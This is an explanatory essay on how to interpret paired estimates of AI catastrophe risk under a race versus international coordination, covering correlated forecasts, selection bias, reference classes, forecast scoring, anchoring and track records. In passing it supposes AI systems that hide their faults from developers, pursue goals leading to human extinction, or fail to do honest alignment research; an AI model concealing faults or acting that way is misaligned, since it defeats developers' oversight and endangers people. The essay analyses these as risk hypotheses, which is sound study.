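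The groups differ partly on timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. A sceptic with this view would see little point in a ten-year slowdown in the 2030s, since it would end four centuries before the danger peaked.

Rosenberg and colleagues list three other long-term disagreements: how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond to the danger. The last is the most relevant to racing. Someone who expects an adequate response assumes some restraint, so they could give a low overall estimate of risk and still give a high one for a race.

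These forecasts rested on general views about how the world works. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans, a more intelligent species, reached new continents. It was also more willing to trust arguments with several steps. One sceptic said a 1% risk was already high, and another thought policy should be the same whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%. So the groups may agree more about what governments should do than about the probabilities.

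For both groups, a highly informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably reasonable, because a shift among trusted peers suggests that they have learned something new. Social pressure may also be a reason, and they couldn't tell the two apart. In either case, people within a group don't form their estimates independently, so counting each estimate as separate evidence overstates how much evidence there is.

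### What correlated estimates are worth

Averaging works because people's errors partly cancel out, one person being too gloomy and another too cheerful. Errors that people share don't cancel. Suppose that n people make equally reliable estimates, each with error variance σ², and that the errors of any two people have correlation r. The variance of the error in their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

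If m people made entirely independent errors, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimates that the group is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten estimates with r = 0.6 are therefore equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.6), or about 1.6, independent ones. With r = 0.2 they would be equivalent to 3.6, and with r = 0.9 to only 1.1. A group of any size is equivalent to at most 1/r independent estimates, which is about 1.7 for r = 0.6.

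The 0.6 is an assumption, because measuring r would require knowing how wrong each person was, and nobody knows the true risk. If r were 0.6 for every pair, the seven people in the table would count as about 1.5 independent estimates. If r were 0.8 among the four who know each other's work, 0.3 among the three forum writers and zero between the two groups, they would count as about 3. The true correlation between the groups is presumably above zero, since they read and write for overlapping audiences.

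Adding outsiders helps much more than adding insiders. If r is 0.6, expanding a group from ten members to twenty raises its worth from 1.56 to 1.61 independent estimates. Adding one person whose errors are uncorrelated with the group's raises it to 2.56, if that person gets about 39% of the weight in the average. An experienced forecaster who had never read *AI 2040* might be a good candidate, as might a Chinese AI researcher, though each would need a clear description of the slowdown that doesn't suggest what estimate to give.

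Correlation can have harmless causes. If ten people pool everything they know and all arrive at 30%, the formula counts them as a single estimate, but that estimate is unusually well informed. The serious problem is a shared mistake. For instance, a group might have the wrong idea of how AI systems acquire goals, and discussing it among themselves wouldn't correct it.

However, a shared mistake about the level of risk needn't distort the odds ratio between the two scenarios. If everyone in Lifland's circle overstates the odds of takeover threefold in both a race and a slowdown, correcting his figures would change 75% to 50% and 28% to about 11%. The risk is much lower in both scenarios, but the odds ratio is still 7.7. Pessimism that people might pick up from their colleagues therefore cancels out of the ratio if it raises both odds by the same factor.

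A shared mistake about what extra time achieves would not cancel out. If *AI 2040* overestimates the chance that AIs can do honest alignment research, the slowdown is more dangerous than it claims, and all its odds ratios are too high. The forecasters' close agreement about the slowdown could reflect a well-tested argument, but none of them has seen a slowdown, and they worked out together what one would look like.

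## How much weight can the gap between two numbers bear?

Suppose a well-informed forecaster with no ties to the *AI 2040* team puts the risk of catastrophe at 48% if developers race and 17% if they coordinate. A world whose governments manage to coordinate probably differs from a racing world in other ways, and some of those differences might make it safer even without a treaty. The gap between the two numbers is therefore not the effect of racing alone, and it doesn't show that a treaty would remove nearly two-thirds of the risk.

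### How coordinated worlds differ

A forecaster could estimate the risk at 48% given a race and 17% given coordination while believing that coordination only halves the risk. The forecaster might see a 50% chance that AI systems will give clear warning signs by misbehaving in obvious ways before they become dangerous. Developers could then see what is going wrong, so the risk in a race would be 30%. Otherwise, AI systems would hide their faults, and the risk in a race would be 60%. Coordination would halve the risk in both cases, to 15% and 30%. Warning signs would also persuade governments to coordinate, so the chance of coordination would be 40% with them and only 5% without them.

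Out of 2,000 such worlds, the forecaster would expect:

| | Racing worlds | Catastrophes among them | Coordinating worlds | Catastrophes among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear warning signs | 600 | 180 | 400 | 60 |
| No clear warning signs | 950 | 570 | 50 | 15 |
| Total | 1,550 | 750 | 450 | 75 |

The risk is 750/1,550, or about 48%, in the worlds that race and 75/450, or about 17%, in the worlds that coordinate. This nearly threefold gap is larger than the true effect because 89% of the coordinating worlds have warning signs, compared with 39% of the racing ones. If all 2,000 worlds raced, the risk would be 45%, and if all of them coordinated, it would be 22.5%.

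The bias can also run the other way, as in the prediction-market example, where a treaty was likelier if alignment was hard. Only the chances of coordination change in this table:

| Chance of coordination with / without warning signs | Risk in a race | Risk with coordination | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% / 5% | 48% | 17% | 2.9 |
| 20% / 20% | 45% | 22.5% | 2.0 |
| 5% / 40% | 42% | 28% | 1.5 |

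When coordination is unlikely, nearly all of the distortion is in the coordination estimate. Racing worlds are the great majority, so they resemble the average world, while the few that coordinate may be very unusual. Most people who give paired estimates think coordination is unlikely.

This problem affects some of the published pairs more than others. Lifland asked what would happen if the US attempted each plan from early 2029, which is close to changing only the plan and holding the rest of the world fixed. Greenblatt ordered his plans by political will, and a world with enough will for ten years of close cooperation probably also has more careful companies and better-informed officials. The forum essay's 5% is for a single global project, which its author thinks is quite unlikely, so a world that managed it would be unusual in other ways too.

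Even if coordination had no effect on risk, the selection in the first example would produce risks of 48% and 33%, an odds ratio of 1.9. That is enough to explain the gap between niplav's personal estimates of 60% and 45%, but it falls well short of Lifland's odds ratio of 7.7. For selection alone to produce a ratio of 7.7, the odds of coordination would have to be 7.7 times as high in worlds that were going to survive anyway as in worlds heading for catastrophe.

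A forecaster can reduce the bias by estimating both risks for each kind of world, then averaging them with the same weights. In the example, this gives 45% and 22.5%. This method corrects only for differences the forecaster has thought of.

Probabilities of AI catastrophe have a more basic problem than unreliability, according to a reader's comment on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology. Policymakers need to know what a policy would change, which requires a baseline without it. For climate change, the baseline is a world where nobody makes a special effort to cut emissions. The reader argued that AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems controllable as part of making a good product, and concluded that the probabilities are useless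 for policy. A paired estimate avoids this objection if it compares two realistic plans, since neither has to represent zero effort. The objection is stronger against Greenblatt's Plan E, which includes almost no work on safety.

### Guesses without a baseline

Most critics object to any probability of AI catastrophe, whether it is given alone or as one of a pair. These critics found a large audience in September 2026, when, according to Axios, an esoteric debate among researchers suddenly became a concern of lawmakers, investors and millions of ordinary people. Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Estimates of the chance of rain rest on physics and centuries of records, and estimates of the chance of dying in a plane crash rest on a century of flights, but estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction have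 no comparable basis.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the argument more carefully, describing three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The forecaster can count similar past events, as car insurers do, but that requires a reference class, a set of cases like the one in question. The forecaster can also calculate the probability from a theory. Scientists combine these two methods for asteroids. They extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of large ones, and use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would darken the skies and ruin agriculture. Without cases or a theory, the forecaster can only offer a judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasoning behind the 2022 tournament's forecasts and found mostly the same speculation that ordinary people engage in.

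The best reply is that a reference class is always partly a matter of choice. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who identified superforecasters, points out that a Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015 but could also be classed as a failed negotiation or a forced currency conversion. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the difference is one of degree and don't object in principle to assigning probabilities to unique events.

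One forum writer collected reference classes for extinction caused by superhuman AI, including animals that died out after humans arrived, earlier inventions that looked threatening, and faulty consumer products. Different ways of combining them gave estimates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for the chance of extinction by 2070.

A single reference class can also give very different answers. If something hasn't happened in n attempts, one standard formula puts its chance on the next attempt at 0.5/(n + 1). Someone who counts 7 threatening inventions gets about 6%, and someone who divides them more finely into 81 gets 0.6%. The collection may be enough to rebut the claim that any worry about AI is baseless, but it can't support a choice between 2% and 15%. None of its classes compares technologies that rivals raced to build with technologies they agreed to develop slowly, which a paired estimate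 would need.

### Forecasts nobody can score

Forecasters without a theory can still earn trust through their track record. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economics writer Tim Harford (2026) describes how Tetlock made vague experts accountable by tying each forecast to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford notes that this is "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is that everyone will die.

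A partial answer is to forecast smaller disasters that people would survive. The Forecasting Research Institute's AI forecasters do this for losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of humanity. Harford reports that they put the chance of AI killing around a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. If the forecasters are right about the smaller losses, that would be some reason to trust them on the larger ones.

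Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that accuracy in forecasting common events is good evidence of accuracy in forecasting rare ones. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a forecast below 1%. That forecaster could overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet it would take around 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure of telling the two apart with the logarithmic score, and around a trillion with the Brier score, both standard measures of accuracy.

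Those numbers depend on a demanding set-up, in which the two forecasters answer different questions and agree on 99% of the probabilities. If both answered the same questions, and every question had a true probability below 1%, about a thousand questions would be enough under the logarithmic score. A tournament devoted to rare events could therefore detect the exaggeration, but it wouldn't show that skill at forecasting other rare events carries over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor ask what anyone would think if an excellent election forecaster announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year.

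They also suspect that scoring pushes estimates up. If a forecaster finds 0.01%, 0.1% and 10% equally plausible, the scoring rules reward reporting the average, 3.4%, rather than the middle value, 0.1%. This seems less damaging than they suggest, because the average is also the right figure to use in a decision. A government should take into account a one-in-three chance that the risk is 10%.

Gaps are harder to score than single probabilities, because the world will follow only one path. If the US and China sign a treaty and nothing goes wrong, the outcome will be some evidence about the risk with a treaty but no direct evidence about the risk of a race.

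### What a percentage implies

Valentine (2026) argues in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* that most listeners don't hear an AI researcher's "20%" as only a report of the speaker's own uncertainty, which is how the researchers' defenders often describe it. The percentages people usually get from experts, such as rain forecasts and the odds of surviving surgery, come from a well-understood procedure. A client whose financial adviser gave a 0.05% chance of going bust, then admitted to having guessed, would feel angry even if the guess was sincere.

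People also drop the conditions attached to estimates when they repeat them. Shendruk's article, for example, correctly quotes Hubinger as saying "within the next decade" but then restates his claim as extinction by 2030. This is a bigger problem for paired estimates, which mean little without a description of the race and the alternative.

Giving a number doesn't ensure that people understand each other. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would prefer to "cut the charade" and have experts say plainly that they are worried. But words can be more ambiguous than numbers. "Unlikely but far from impossible" could mean 2% to one listener and 30% to another, and two people who both call a treaty "much safer" may never discover that one means a few percentage points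 less risk and the other means fifty.

The gap between two rough estimates can be very rough. Ord says his estimates could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction. If Lifland's odds for the race and for the slowdown each had that margin of error, and the errors were unrelated, his odds ratio of 7.7 would range from about 1.6 to 36. Errors that shifted both odds by the same factor would cancel out, so the range could be much narrower. It would help if forecasters said which kind of error they think is more likely.

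### Anchors and framing

People asked to estimate an uncertain number tend to start from whatever figure is in front of them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey that may show this, in which 421 people predicted AI progress over 2025. The form gave the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part was months out of date. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the true figure was $30.4 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic were already at about $6.4 billion when 2025 began, so forecasters who started from there and expected revenue to triple would have said $19 billion. The old figure may explain part of the error, though most of it came from underestimating growth.

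Narayanan and Kapoor expect the published results of the 2022 tournament to have a similar effect on later tournaments. Reciprocal scoring would make this worse, because it rewards forecasters for predicting each other's answers, and the old median is an obvious guess. The estimates could then converge even if forecasters learned nothing new about AI.

Asking someone for two numbers hints that they should differ. The same effect appears in the scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) finished its "race" ending first, then wrote the "slowdown" branch because they wanted to show a more hopeful outcome. That is a reasonable way to write a scenario, but it means readers can't treat the contrast between the endings as a finding.

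A survey could avoid the hint by asking a random half of its respondents only about a race and the other half only about a slowdown. Opinions vary so much that the survey would need a large sample to measure the difference reliably. The selection problem would also remain unless the slowdown question explained why governments had agreed to slow down.

### Who has to justify what

Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with government policy. They hold that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they think restrictions on AI would do this. In their view, supporters of restrictions who cite high estimates must justify those estimates and answer worries about exaggeration. The essay lists several reasons to suspect exaggeration, including that a high p(doom) has become a way to signal commitment in the AI safety community.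 Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons for underestimation, which they consider less persuasive and, given who bears the burden of proof, out of scope.

Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. In the discussion that followed on AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander agreed but replied that, because the risk is uncertain, the policies should also help if it is high. He also noticed that they call restrictions on AI "likely to increase" existential risk. That claim compares the risk in two worlds, so it faces the same difficulties as Lifland's 47 points. Someone who rejects all such comparisons has no more basis for opposing a slowdown on safety grounds than for supporting one.

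### An outsider works through the arguments

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers tries to form a view without being an expert. He says he took up the question after Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, left mathematical research for AI safety and founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Gowers joined its scientific advisory panel because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. He had been avoiding the subject, partly for fear of where it would lead. He wondered whether, if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he could look his baby grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce it.

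He thinks of the debate as having layers, with the arguments that come to mind first at the bottom, then the usual replies, then the replies to those. In a long, unreleased recorded conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025, his main argument was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. He now places most of what he said then in the bottom layer. Soares and Yudkowsky's book, which he read within 24 hours, was better than he expected and helped him organise his thoughts. He is too uncertain to argue for a particular position, and mainly hopes that readers who dismiss the risk will learn the counterarguments.

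An outsider can judge an estimate that has no track record by how far the forecaster has followed the arguments behind it. In the debate about slowdowns, a first objection is that China would take the lead, and the reply is that a treaty would bind China too. The next objection is that China could cheat, and the reply to that concerns how many chips inspectors would miss. A forecaster who sees little value in coordination because of the first objection has thought less about the question than one who has reached the argument about chips, even if both say 40%.

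Gowers also gives an example of a gap too small for anyone to check. If mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, he writes, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million. The multiplication is right, but nobody could use the work on reference classes or track records to tell a reduction of 0.1 percentage points from none at all. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward justifies belief in God. Tsimerman thinks an international treaty to slow AI would probably have a far bigger effect than better theory.

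### The record on nearer questions

The 2022 tournament asked 172 questions, and the outcomes of 38 are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress and that superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to the progress that occurred.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
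|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology, nuclear weapons and bioweapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than simple rules such as assuming that nothing would change. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, which counts against Shendruk's claim that combining guesses achieves nothing. But it helped on questions where the forecasters had real evidence.

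AI has progressed in mathematics faster than almost everyone expected. In December 2024 the median AI researcher didn't expect AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to one of those in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, forecast that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark at the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. Company leaders' forecasts were more accurate. Todd found that a good rule would have been to assume that whatever they promised within six months would take between six and 18.

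*AI 2027* has done well on the same kind of question. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), grading their own work in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, later revised to about 75%. They judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, and scores on a leading coding test were behind it. Todd ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts, but the figure behind that ranking, 70–90% of the predicted pace, also comes from the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario.

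The survey that Epoch AI analysed had similar results for people who worry about AI. Three-quarters of its respondents gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes as bad as extinction. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected it later.

### Why the record says little about catastrophe

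The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between tournament forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of existential risk were all close to zero. People who say that short-run accuracy discredits superforecasters' low estimates, or vindicates *AI 2027*, are relying on a link that the best available data doesn't show.

Mistakes about the speed of AI progress matter for anyone whose low risk estimate depends on expecting slow progress. But the superforecasters' answers suggest that expected speed explains only part of their disagreement with the AI experts. Even assuming AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction risk was only 1%, against the experts' 6%. The rest of the disagreement is about what powerful AI would do and how people would respond, and benchmark scores are poor evidence about either.

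The forecasting record is also weakest on politics, which decides whether countries race. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The scenario correctly described chatbots, models that write notes to themselves, and the size of the largest training run in 2024. It wrongly predicted a great surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological camps. *AI 2027* expected China to merge its leading AI projects by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete. Nardo thinks forecasters did well on technology by extending straight lines on graphs, and that no graph shows whether the US and China will negotiate.

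Other forecasts fit this pattern. The median respondent in Epoch AI's survey expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was about 0.6%. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades an influential 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It finds three of the major predictions on track and one, that freely available models would fade, clearly wrong. According to the scorecard, this miss affects the essay's geopolitical argument, because a country's lead gives it less time than the essay supposed if rivals can download models nearly as good as the leader's.

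This applies more to the coordination estimate than to the race estimate. The risk in a race depends heavily on technology, while the risk under a treaty also depends on whether two governments comply with it for a decade, and forecasters have had little success with such questions.

### Ranking policies

A forecaster can be unsure of every number and still be confident of their order, as Lifland is. Ranking estimates takes less accuracy than measuring the gap between them. A ranking still holds if errors raise all the estimates together, but it holds under moderate selection only if the gap is large. Lifland's estimates of 50% for sabotaging China and 55% for domestic regulation are too close to show which plan is safer, whereas a difference of 47 points leaves much more room for error.

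One essayist became frustrated at hearing people at AI companies use the phrase "probability of doom" fatalistically, as if their own choices couldn't change the outcome. Giving separate estimates for racing and coordination at least discourages that habit by tying each number to a choice.

### Exposing assumptions

Writing down a probability forces a person to decide what has to happen, and in what order, before a catastrophe. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus defends probabilities partly on similar grounds, as a complement to scenario planning. He or she also argues that probabilities make people accountable, which is true mainly of forecasts that can later be checked against what happened.

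Harford's story about a maker of mainframe computers shows why numbers need a scenario beside them. The company carefully forecast world demand for computing power, but didn't think seriously about whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Even a correct forecast of the total would not have saved it from making the wrong product. Similarly, "17% with coordination" helps a government very little unless it knows who has agreed to what and who checks that they comply.

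Working out an estimate can be useful even if nobody adopts the number. *Will AI end everything*, a 2023 talk, mostly explained how one speaker thinks about the question, although it did reach an estimate. Listeners most often said it helped them feel able to think about the risk themselves instead of deferring to others.

### Finding the question on which two people differ

Two people can give the same pair of estimates for different reasons. Suppose Dev holds the beliefs in the warning-signs example, and so estimates the risk at 48% for a race and 17% for coordination. Elena gives the same estimates but thinks all worlds are much alike and that coordination itself cuts the risk by nearly two-thirds. If a new president signed a treaty for reasons unrelated to AI, Dev would expect the risk to fall from 45% to 22.5%, while Elena would expect it to fall from 48% to 17%.

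Dev and Elena could find out where they disagree by asking each other for the risk in worlds with and without clear warning signs. Dev would give a different figure for each world and Elena would give the same figure for both, so they disagree about whether visible misbehaviour makes AI safer to develop. That question is much easier to investigate than the chance of extinction. Developers could count how many serious faults in their models showed up in testing before release and how many appeared only afterwards, then check whether the faults found early led to lasting fixes.
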